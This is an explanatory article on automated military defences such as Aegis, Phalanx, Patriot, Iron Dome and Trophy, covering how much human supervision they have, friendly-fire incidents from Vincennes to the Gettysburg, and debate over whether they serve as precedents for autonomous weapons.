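# Automated defences such as Aegis, Trophy and C-RAM as precedents for autonomous weapons

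## How automated defences detect, decide and fire

Automated defences find incoming missiles, rockets, shells or aircraft and shoot them down with little or no human action between detection and firing. Navies mount them on warships, armies place them around bases and cities, and some tanks carry small versions on the turret. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, to Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory during the Second World War. Radars and computers have improved since then, but the survey found that the operating principle has not changed. It also found that at least 89 countries have automatic air defences.

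An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Since 2014 diplomats have discussed whether to restrict such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Many governments cite missile defences as examples of autonomy that the world already accepts. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the US policy on autonomy in weapons, does the same in *Army of None* (2018). How far this precedent applies depends first on what the defences do by themselves and what people still do.

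### Three roles for a person

The usual terms classify weapons by the human's role in choosing and attacking a target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines them as follows.

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires.
- **Human on the loop**, or supervised autonomy: the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
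- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon engages by itself and no person can intervene in time.

The human role depends on the mode in which a crew runs a system, and many systems offer more than one. This probably explains most of the gap between SIPRI's count of 89 countries and Scharre and Horowitz's "at least 30". SIPRI counted countries with any automatic or semi-automatic air defence, while Scharre and Horowitz counted only those with a supervised autonomous mode in service or in development.

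The role also depends little on how sophisticated the machine is. A thermostat is very simple, yet it runs without supervision. The older defences are closer to a thermostat than to modern machine learning. An April 2026 paper by the US policy group ARI describes Aegis and Patriot as deterministic "if-then" software, in which a given input yields a given output and engineers can trace why.

### From detection to firing

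Every system follows roughly the same sequence: detect, track, classify, predict the point of impact, fire, assess. A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the reflections. Vehicle systems may also use infrared or ultraviolet sensors. Successive readings give the object's position and velocity, which the computer uses to build a track.

According to SIPRI, most systems identify a threat by trajectory and speed alone. The software of Phalanx, the US Navy's last-ditch gun, engages an object only if it is getting closer, its predicted path will hit the ship, and its speed falls between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust. These checks do not establish what the object is. Larger missile defences often add an identification friend or foe system, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of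 one does not prove that it is hostile. Such systems are uncommon on close-in weapon systems, the short-range guns and launchers that form a ship's last defence. Crews also load the flight paths of civil and friendly military aircraft, which the system uses to mark out zones where it may safely fire.

When several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them by preset rules. A close-in weapon usually fires at the most imminent one first. The sensors then check whether that target is still coming, and the system either fires again or moves to the next target.

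### The time budget

The case for letting a machine run this sequence alone rests on the time available to respond, which is the incoming threat's distance divided by its speed. The figures below are illustrative round numbers and do not describe any particular weapon.

| Threat | Distance | Speed | Time to impact | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 100 m | 300 m/s | 0.33 s | At best a reflex; no judgement |
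| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | Check the track, consult, approve or veto |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 900 m/s | 28 s | Approve or veto a shot the computer has prepared |

The 25 km figure comes from the curve of the Earth. A radar can detect a low target at up to about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. For an antenna at 15 m and a missile at 5 m, this gives 25 km. Extending that range requires a higher radar, such as one on an aircraft, rather than better electronics on the ship.

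The third of a second available against the grenade is just long enough for a person expecting a signal to press a button, since simple reactions take around a quarter of a second. It leaves no time to look at anything. ARI proposes five seconds as the legal minimum for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, but exempts time-critical defences.

At sea, a person does have time to respond, at least against a single missile. Suppose a crew needs 50 seconds to handle each engagement by hand and can handle only one at a time. It can deal with one subsonic missile in the 83 seconds available, but if two arrive together, the second shot comes at 100 seconds, which is too late. A saturation attack uses more simultaneous threats than operators can handle one by one. The risk of such an attack is the main reason navies want an automatic mode, even though their crews can usually manage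 without it.

### Phalanx and Aegis

Phalanx pairs a 20 mm rotary gun with a search radar and a tracking radar, and has been at sea since 1980. Watts and Bode (2021) report in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* that it has a manual and an automatic mode, and that crews use the automatic one when they expect to have no time to deliberate. In that mode the search radar picks up a threat at about 10 miles and the software assigns it a priority. The fire-control radar locks on at 5 miles and the gun opens fire at about 2. A missile travelling at 300 m/s covers the distance between detection and opening fire in about 43 seconds, and one at 900 m/s in about 14. An operator can override the gun in that time, but it does not need the operator's approval to fire. Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, that the activated system can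 detect, track and engage "without immediate human supervision". Goalkeeper, the Dutch equivalent, also carries out every step from surveillance to destruction and then selects the next target itself.

People are more involved when the targets are slower. Early versions of the Block 1B Phalanx, which added a defence against small boats, needed an operator to aim the gun at the boats using optical sensors.

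Aegis is a much larger combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and long-range missiles. Scharre's account, which draws on a visit to a Navy simulation centre and conversations with Captain Galluch, a former destroyer commander, is the most detailed public description of how a crew shares decisions with such a system. Aegis has four settings for engagements.

- **Manual:** sailors carry out each engagement against a radar track themselves.
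- **Semi-Auto:** the computer works out part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM:** the computer does more of the work, but a person must still take a positive action before the missile goes.
- **Auto-Special:** the computer fires at anything that meets its parameters unless a person stops it.

Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. The other three keep a person in it, despite the name of the third.

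The crew applies these settings through "doctrine statements", rules that tie a type of threat to a level of automation. One statement might put aircraft under Auto SM and another put cruise missiles, which give less warning, under Auto-Special. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. On arrival the crew tests them against local traffic to see whether anything in peacetime conditions would trigger a launch. Some statements are for ordinary conditions and others are for saturation, and the captain can group the saturation statements so that one button activates them all. Only the captain, or the watch officer if the captain has delegated the power in writing, may activate doctrine. Galluch told Scharre that he had sailed the Gulf for months with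 no doctrine active, and would want it only when threats came in faster than ten or twelve people on watch could follow. SIPRI likewise reports that Aegis ships reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

The system also has a physical lock, the Fire Inhibit Switch. The peacetime tests are safe because no voltage reaches the weapons, whatever command the computer issues, unless an officer inserts a key and turns it.

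Scharre watched a crew fire simulated shots in each mode. The whole process took well under a minute by hand, and less than half as long in Semi-Auto. In Auto-Special, the missile launched within a few seconds of the officer turning the key, and the officer immediately turned it back. In the last run, Galluch ordered the crew to abort after launch, and the missile destroyed itself in flight a few seconds later.

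These timings are probably close to a best case, since an expert crew was facing one expected target at a time. In the simulator, the officer used the key to unlock firing for a single shot and then locked it again, which comes close to approving that shot. In a real saturation attack, with a dozen missiles inbound, the officer would presumably leave the key turned, so turning it once would allow many launches. The crew could still veto launches, but would have to do so quickly, with little time to study the tracks.

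### Patriot, Centurion, MANTIS and Iron Dome

Patriot, the US Army's mobile air and missile defence battery, can also run with a person either in or on the loop, depending on the circumstances and how imminent the threat is, according to SIPRI. *Waffensystemautonomie*, a paper from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, names Patriot as a case in which the German armed forces already use autonomy in weapons. Aegis and Patriot crews were both formally "on the loop", but the two systems differ in who writes the rules. When Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, operators could choose among a handful of modes, but engineers had fixed the behaviour inside each mode years earlier. Scharre concludes that Aegis automation captures the captain's intentions, whereas Patriot's embodied those of its designers, which the operators might not fully understand.

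Counter-rocket, artillery and mortar (C-RAM) defences protect fixed sites. The American system, Centurion, is a land-based version of the Phalanx naval gun, and US forces used it in Iraq from 2005. SIPRI notes that Centurion engages only incoming projectiles, while the naval version may also fire on surface craft, and attributes this to the greater risk of hitting the wrong target on land. SIPRI assumes that close-in weapons normally run with a human on the loop, inferring this from their role as the last line of defence. It says that information on the rules of engagement is too scarce for detailed comparison. However, Watts and Bode cite Raytheon, the manufacturer, as saying that the newer control stations help land crews to "identify and confirm incoming threats".

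MANTIS, the German C-RAM, has up to six 35 mm guns firing shells that each release 152 tungsten pellets. Its reported response time is four to five seconds and its range 3 km. A mortar bomb at an assumed 300 m/s would cross that range in ten seconds, so the machine's own response uses up about half of the time. Must a person approve the shot? Accounts differ, at least on the surface:

- Watts and Bode report that operators assess the air situation and decide whether to activate the system, after which it works "without further human involvement". They also report that operators can shut it down rapidly if it picks the wrong target or the situation changes. Both statements come from the same publication of the Heinrich Böll Foundation.
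- Altair's *MANTIS w Luftwaffe* (2012), a report in the Polish aviation press on the handover of the first battery, has the system working automatically under operators who supervise it in case it shoots down a civil aircraft.
- A technology assessment that the German parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag, published in 2020 says in its introduction that target selection, the decision to attack and weapon release have so far remained the responsibility of a human commander or operator. Two pages later it gives MANTIS as an example of a defensive autonomous weapon.

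The first two accounts are compatible. A person decides to switch MANTIS on, no one needs to approve each shot, and an operator can stop it. The parliamentary report is harder to reconcile with them, though its sentence is about unmanned weapons in general, and "responsibility" may include that of a commander who only activates the system. In its own analysis, the report also uses "autonomous" only for machines that can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex environment, and says that none yet exist. MANTIS in automatic mode therefore looks like supervised autonomy. However, none of the three sources quotes the German rules of engagement, and Watts and Bode warn that open sources on such systems are vague and sometimes contradictory. Slovakia may now set the rules, since Germany has sent its MANTIS systems there, according to Army Recognition's *Enhancement of German air defense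 from MANTIS to IRIS-T SLM* (2023).

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, covers a town or a stretch of border, and its most distinctive step is predicting where a rocket will land. Once an unguided rocket's motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of its path. Without air resistance, a rocket launched at speed v and angle θ would land v² sin(2θ)/g away. At 300 m/s and 45 degrees, that is about 9.2 km, after 43 seconds of flight. Because distance grows with the square of speed, a 1% error in the measured speed shifts the predicted impact by about 2%, or 180 m, so the system needs a margin around whatever it protects. It compares the predicted point with a map of defended areas and lets rockets bound for open ground fall, so the machine itself decides which attacks warrant an expensive interceptor.

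SIPRI groups Iron Dome with Patriot as a system that can fire with or without a soldier's approval, depending on the nature and imminence of the threat. It cites no Israeli rule on which mode crews normally use, so the need for approval is less clear than popular accounts suggest. Forty-odd seconds of flight would leave time for human approval in many cases, though a shorter shot or a large salvo would not. The evidence therefore doesn't support describing Iron Dome as a system that always fires by itself, or as one that never does.

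### Active protection on vehicles

An active protection system guards a single vehicle. Its sensors detect an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile, and a launcher fires a small interceptor or a blast of fragments to destroy it or knock it off course just before it hits. The Soviet Drozd was the first to enter service, in 1983 according to Scharre and Horowitz. It covered only the forward 60 degrees of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret to protect another side. Russia's Arena followed in 1993 and Israel's Trophy in 2007. Trophy also calculates where the shot came from so the crew can fire back. Israel has a second such system, Iron Fist.

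Active protection systems such as Trophy have no time for a mode with human approval. SIPRI examined 17 models, and all of them carry out the entire sequence alone because the engagement is over too quickly for a person to authorise or even supervise it. Armies therefore compare the systems by reaction time, where the differences are fractions of a second, too short for a crew member to use. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 m away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop it from 10 m. The two figures do not fit any single missile speed, so they must include something besides the reaction itself, perhaps the time needed to form a track.

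The people inside the vehicle switch Trophy on, and they can override it or shut it down if it goes wrong. Published details suggest that on an unmanned vehicle, Trophy turns itself off if the link to the remote operator fails.

### What "supervised" covers

Scharre and Horowitz list Aegis, Phalanx and Trophy as human-supervised autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that a supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong shot and may only be able to prevent the next one. The US Defense Department's definition, which they reproduce, allows for this because it requires that operators be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and one wrong shot may or may not count as unacceptable. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took a stricter view in 2013, saying that the human is in practice out of the loop when the machine decides too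 fast for anyone to use the override.

By that test, Aegis and Trophy belong in different categories. An Aegis crew in Auto-Special can see a track, lock the weapons before the computer fires, and destroy its own missile after launch, so it can veto individual engagements if the threats are few enough to follow. A Trophy crew has no such veto. If infantry are walking beside the tank, where the interceptor's blast could hurt them, the commander can turn the system off and accept the risk from rockets, but only before a rocket is in the air.

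## What happened when automated defences were used

A crew that can veto a machine's shot prevents mistakes only if the crew's assessment is more accurate than the machine's output. In the deadliest accident involving an Aegis ship, the computer's data were correct, but the crew misread them.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighters used the same airfield. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's data tapes did not match the crew's testimony.

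According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily inside its assigned airway and sent a civilian transponder code throughout. Several crew members believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 began when the identification supervisor linked a code to the wrong aircraft. The supervisor queried the airliner from a terminal whose listening window an operator has to move by hand to follow the target. The supervisor left the window over the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and it picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and atmospheric conditions that day carried it unusually far. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track, but the supervisor announced an F-14. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and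 the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, another operator began reporting that it was descending, although the ship's system showed it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the readout on the console in front of him. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude. The captain, who had known of the contact for less than four minutes and was still directing the gun battle, ordered the shot and turned the firing key. Navy medical specialists later suggested that the mistaken report was due to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already sure of the situation unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief.

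Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. He did not find that a fully automatic Aegis would have held its fire. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. He argued that without the F-14 report, the crew would still have labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile" and would probably have acted the same way. In automatic mode, the outcome would have depended on whether the captain's pre-set rules covered an aircraft at that speed and height.

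A difficulty with Crowe's argument is that the captain of the frigate Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away, judged it no threat. He cited its path, the absence of radar emissions and past experience, among other things. His decision was easier, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle, but it shows that it was possible to judge the aircraft correctly at the time.

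Holding fire was also risky. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Fogarty recommended that no one be punished.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the errors began in the automated system. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the battery had first tracked the fighter by mistake.

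*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public account of the two shootdowns. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's follow-up.

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. Patriot batteries had no general air defence role in that war, but they were allowed to fire on such missiles in self-defence, so the misclassification also made the shot permissible. The identification friend or foe system should have caught the error. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that this system performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises.

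After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the system in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a person could check again before any launch. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them and not realising that he was authorising a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher then fired. According to Hawley's reconstruction, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

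An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. His point about training has support from the Defense Science Board, which described the operating protocol as largely automatic and said operators had learned to trust the software.

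Hawley traces that trust to the 1991 Gulf War. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles left too little time for any other mode, and Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 made the Army confident in the automatic one. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

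Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hawley attributes it to the job as much as to the individual. He quotes a general who described a Patriot shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are poor at staying alert through the boredom, and that operators who rarely control the system directly are slow to take over when the panic comes. He thinks a supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is poorly trained.

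Hawley infers the bias from the training, the orders and earlier research on automation. He had also predicted the result, which gives him a stake in the explanation. Neither he nor the board reports how often crews accepted wrong classifications compared with right ones, and the board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. But the board, which had no prediction to defend, also identified trust in the software as a problem. The Army has since taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in operational tests, particularly when events depart from the script.

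### Why a small error rate was enough

One reason blind trust was a mistake in Iraq in particular is that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. By the board's count, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. If the system correctly flags all nine missiles and wrongly flags a fraction *p* of the friendly sorties, the chance that a flagged object is a missile is 9 / (9 + 41,000*p*).

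| Friendly sorties wrongly flagged | False missiles | Real missiles | Chance that a flagged object is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

A system that correctly identified 99.9% of friendly sorties would therefore produce more than four false alarms for every real missile. An operator who knew only that error rate should doubt most alarms.

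The last row matches the two aircraft that Patriot shot down, but it does not measure Patriot's error rate. Some misclassifications presumably never led to a launch, and the false track in the F/A-18 case came from interference, which does not necessarily increase with the number of flights. A single sortie could also pass many batteries, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. At two million observations, one fatal error per million would produce two shootdowns.

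The same error rate matters much less in a heavy attack. If there were 900 incoming missiles and the same friendly traffic, and the system wrongly flagged 1 sortie in 1,000, about 96% of the objects it flagged would be missiles. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design, but it wanted more operator control in Iraq because friendly flights there outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

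### Phalanx accidents

On 25 February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. By the usual account, the Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the Missouri without causing serious injury. In that account, the gun fired at the wrong target, but the crew had put it in automatic mode with a friendly ship in the line of fire.

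In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US A-6 during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun, which fired on the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators reportedly found that an officer had given the order to fire too early. The gun also contributed to the accident because it did not distinguish the target from the aircraft towing it.

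### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the strike group. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for another cruise missile. Both aviators ejected before the interceptor hit. A second interceptor passed within one or two plane lengths of another F/A-18.

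TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation in detail. The ship's identification friend or foe system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had also been dropping out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Some of the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group whose air defence it was coordinating.

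The investigators treated the launch as the captain's decision and called it "neither responsible nor prudent", and nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis fired by itself. Their verdict was harsher than Fogarty's, partly because they judged the captain of the Gettysburg by all the information available to him, whereas Fogarty judged the captain of the Vincennes by what his crew had told him. The Vincennes shot would look much worse by the later standard, since a console in the same room showed a climbing aircraft.

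Accounts also differ on how far the equipment was to blame. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and weak cohesion across the group, but does not mention the faulty systems. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The crew had an inaccurate tactical picture and too little practice in spotting its errors. Navy officers told reporters that the identification fault affected other ships too, and that the service had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies.

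### The 2026 war with Iran

Most of the seemingly relevant friendly-fire cases from the 2026 war do not involve an automated defence. On 2 March, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three US F-15Es to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a ground battery. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* soon relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter had fired. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* noted that the US military had not publicly confirmed this. If the report is right, the case provides little evidence about automated defences.

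The F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December also appears to have been shot at by another aircraft. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) quotes a preliminary US assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". A full investigation is under way.

A Patriot missile was involved in an explosion over a residential part of Sitra, Bahrain, on 9 March, which Bahrain said injured 32 people. *Bahrain cites Patriot interception March 9 Iranian drone incident* (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026) reports that the US military called it a direct Iranian drone strike, but that Bahrain's government later acknowledged a Patriot had taken part in intercepting a drone there. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated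 interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood, and noted the absence of drone debris. Reuters examined their work in *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*. None of these accounts establishes which mode the battery was in. The harm may also have had little to do with target selection, since intercepting the right target can still injure people below.

### How complete the accident record is

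Armed forces investigate when they lose an aircraft or kill civilians, and the United States sometimes publishes the result. Near misses usually stay secret. The near miss involving a second F/A-18 at the Gettysburg is public largely because the first one crashed, and the close calls that Hawley mentions from the 1991 war are known only from anecdotes. Most routine successes are also secret, including times when a crew correctly stopped a machine or a machine correctly held fire.

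Nobody outside the armed forces can calculate an accident rate for these systems, because the number of hours they have spent in automatic mode is not public. The public record also omits near misses, which makes the systems look safer than they are, and routine hours of operation, which makes them look more dangerous. It draws heavily on incidents from one country, although many others have such defences.

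### Interception rates

Claims of success also need care because the figures usually come from the government that bought the system or the company that sells it. The best-documented dispute is over Patriot. After the 1991 war, the US Army claimed success against more than 70% of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and more than 40% over Israel. Two MIT scientists who studied television footage put the rate close to zero. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues review the Army's studies and the MIT analysis in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999). Much of the gap depends on how success is defined, because an interceptor can hit a missile or push it off course and still leave the warhead intact.

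The 2003 results are more certain. The Defense Science Board used data from other sensors to count eight successes and one probable success in nine engagements. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), a Military.com article, reports a more sceptical analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information. She pointed out that Patriot had faced slower missiles than the Scuds of 1991 and had failed to deal with low-flying cruise missiles. The board acknowledged the slower speeds but argued that the missiles' short range and the need to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude made the task harder.

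Israel's government claimed that Iron Dome stopped about 85% of rockets in 2012 and about 90% in 2014, excluding those it let fall on open ground. Theodore Postol, one of the two MIT scientists in the Patriot dispute, estimated that it destroyed the warhead in perhaps 5% of cases. He based this on photographs of smoke trails that seemed to show interceptors approaching from behind or from the side. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, estimated that Iron Dome stopped 59–75% of threatening rockets in 2014. The low number of Israeli deaths is consistent with a fairly effective defence, but sirens and shelters also saved lives, so the interception rate can't be determined from casualties alone. Armstrong's estimate seems more plausible than the government's or Postol's, though it relies on official Israeli data.

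Evidence on the other two systems is thinner. US officials credited Centurion, the American C-RAM gun, with more than 100 interceptions in Iraq, but without the number of attempts, this figure does not give a success rate. Trophy's manufacturer, Rafael, and the Israeli army said that its first combat interception was near Gaza in March 2011 and that no tank carrying it was lost in the 2014 war. An independent estimate of Trophy's effectiveness would need the number of rockets and missiles that would otherwise have hit those tanks, which the Israeli army is best placed to know.

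## Scharre's case for supervised autonomy, its critics and the flash war analogy

Scharre describes the Vincennes and Patriot accidents at length in *Army of None* but concludes that armed forces still need automated defences. He argues that a ship or base could survive a barrage when most incoming rounds were likely to miss. Guided missiles usually hit, so the defender has to shoot them down, and an attacker can launch enough at once to overwhelm a crew working by hand.

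He then argues that armed forces have kept the risks of automation within narrow limits:

- At least 30 countries have such defences, and they use them only for the immediate defence of bases and crewed vehicles.
- Attacks in these settings can come too fast for people to handle.
- The weapons generally fire at objects, such as missiles, rockets and aircraft, and not at people.
- Operators watch in real time and are physically beside the weapon, so they could disable it even if it stopped responding to commands.

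Scharre does not extend this approval to weapons that nobody supervises. He compares using one to switching Aegis to Auto-Special, turning the firing key and having everyone leave the ship. He thinks the main question about any autonomous weapon is how much damage it could do after a failure before a person can step in. When he put the empty-ship idea to Captain Galluch, a former destroyer commander, Galluch said that people would need long testing to trust such a weapon, and that the first ones would produce "a Vincennes-like response".

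The distinction between objects and people is weaker than it sounds, because Scharre counts aircraft as objects, and everyone who died in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns was aboard an aircraft. Some naval guns also have a wider range of targets. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) quote the Russian arms exporter's claim that the AK-630M-2 can fire on "open enemy manpower" ashore, though this doesn't necessarily mean that it selects such targets automatically.

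On-site operators help most when a weapon keeps firing after a fault, but even then they may fail to stop it. They do little to prevent a single wrong shot. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned on a firing range and killed nine soldiers, although an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Scharre thinks the fault was mechanical and does not class the gun as autonomous, but people standing beside an automatic defence could also fail to stop it.

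### How many countries have them

The figure of 30 operators comes from Scharre and Horowitz and is a minimum. Their appendix lists 16 selected systems, some still in development. They name 29 operators, counting Taiwan, and mention a rumoured sale to Singapore. They say 25 navies use Phalanx but name only 16, so up to nine more operators could be missing. The list also omits Iron Dome, MANTIS and Russia's long-range air defences.

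SIPRI's total is higher mainly because it includes semi-automatic systems. The oldest model in its count that is still in use is the Soviet S-75 Dvina, from 1957. Bode and Watts still relied on SIPRI's total in 2021, and also cited an estimate for close-in weapons alone.

| Source | What it counts | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre and Horowitz, 2015 | Defences with a supervised autonomous mode (selected examples) | At least 30 |
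| SIPRI, 2017 | Automatic or semi-automatic air defences | At least 89 |
| SIPRI, 2017 | Active protection systems on vehicles | 10 |
| Estimate cited by Bode and Watts | Close-in weapon systems on ships, about 2,000 in all | More than 45 |

The number of countries with supervised autonomy is probably nearer 45 than 30, since SIPRI assumes that close-in weapons normally run with a human on the loop. Active protection systems, which leave the crew no time for a veto, were much rarer. SIPRI found clear reports of their use in combat only for Israel and Russia. These counts are a better measure of ownership than of use, because they don't record how often crews switch on an automatic mode.

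### Aegis and Patriot

Scharre uses the two American systems to compare two theories of accidents. According to Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a fault in one part spreads before anyone can step in. The second theory comes from research on high-reliability organisations, some of which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They train hard, expect failures and study near misses. The US submarine force, for example, lost 16 boats to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict inspection programme, and had lost no boat certified under it by the time Scharre wrote.

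Scharre counts Aegis crews as high-reliability groups, but not the Patriot crews of 2003. He points to differences in who writes the rules and in experience. Galluch had served for 18 years, including on three earlier Aegis ships, before he took command of a destroyer. A 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision to fire on the British Tornado.

Aegis crews also use their system at sea every day, which shows them how well they are doing. Hawley told Scharre that Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment". The Army judged commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, which gave them a reason not to make the training too demanding.

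This explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few cases: two Patriot shootdowns in one war, and one Aegis shootdown in 1988 followed by almost thirty years in which Scharre found no similar Aegis accident. The Patriot crews were also at war under crowded skies, while Aegis ships spent much of those thirty years in peacetime. The record therefore can't show how much of the difference came from training and how much from exposure to combat.

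Scharre wrote that the Navy had managed these hazards "at least during peacetime", and that no training fully prepares a crew for the surprises of war. The Gettysburg shootdown in 2024 supports that warning. Investigators criticised the crew's preparation, which also supports his view that organisation matters. But his high opinion of Aegis crews rested on a run of safe years, which the shootdown ended.

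The Vincennes case does not fit Scharre's argument neatly. He treats it as the reverse of the Patriot cases, because the Patriot crews trusted the machine too much, whereas the Vincennes crew misread correct data. He thinks more automation might have helped, because a system with well-written rules should not have fired on an aircraft that was following an airline route and sending a civilian code. That would have depended on the rules the captain had approved. Scharre also says an Iranian F-14 took off close to the airliner, whereas the Pentagon's investigation traced the military code to an aircraft that was probably on the ground.

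In either version, an Aegis crew made the mistake with a person deciding whether to fire. The case supports the argument about training only as an example of what happened before training improved. Hawley says the Navy spent heavily afterwards on learning how to use Aegis better. SIPRI draws the more general lesson that supervision can cause problems if the crew is poorly trained or the display is too complex to read quickly.

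Scharre writes that US submariners, carrier deck crews and Aegis operators meet the conditions for high reliability, but that military organisations in general do not. Hawley doubted that even the US Army could meet them. If Scharre is right, his count of the dozens of countries with automated defences is weaker evidence of safety, because those countries may not use them as carefully as the US Navy does at its best.

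### Does long use make them acceptable?

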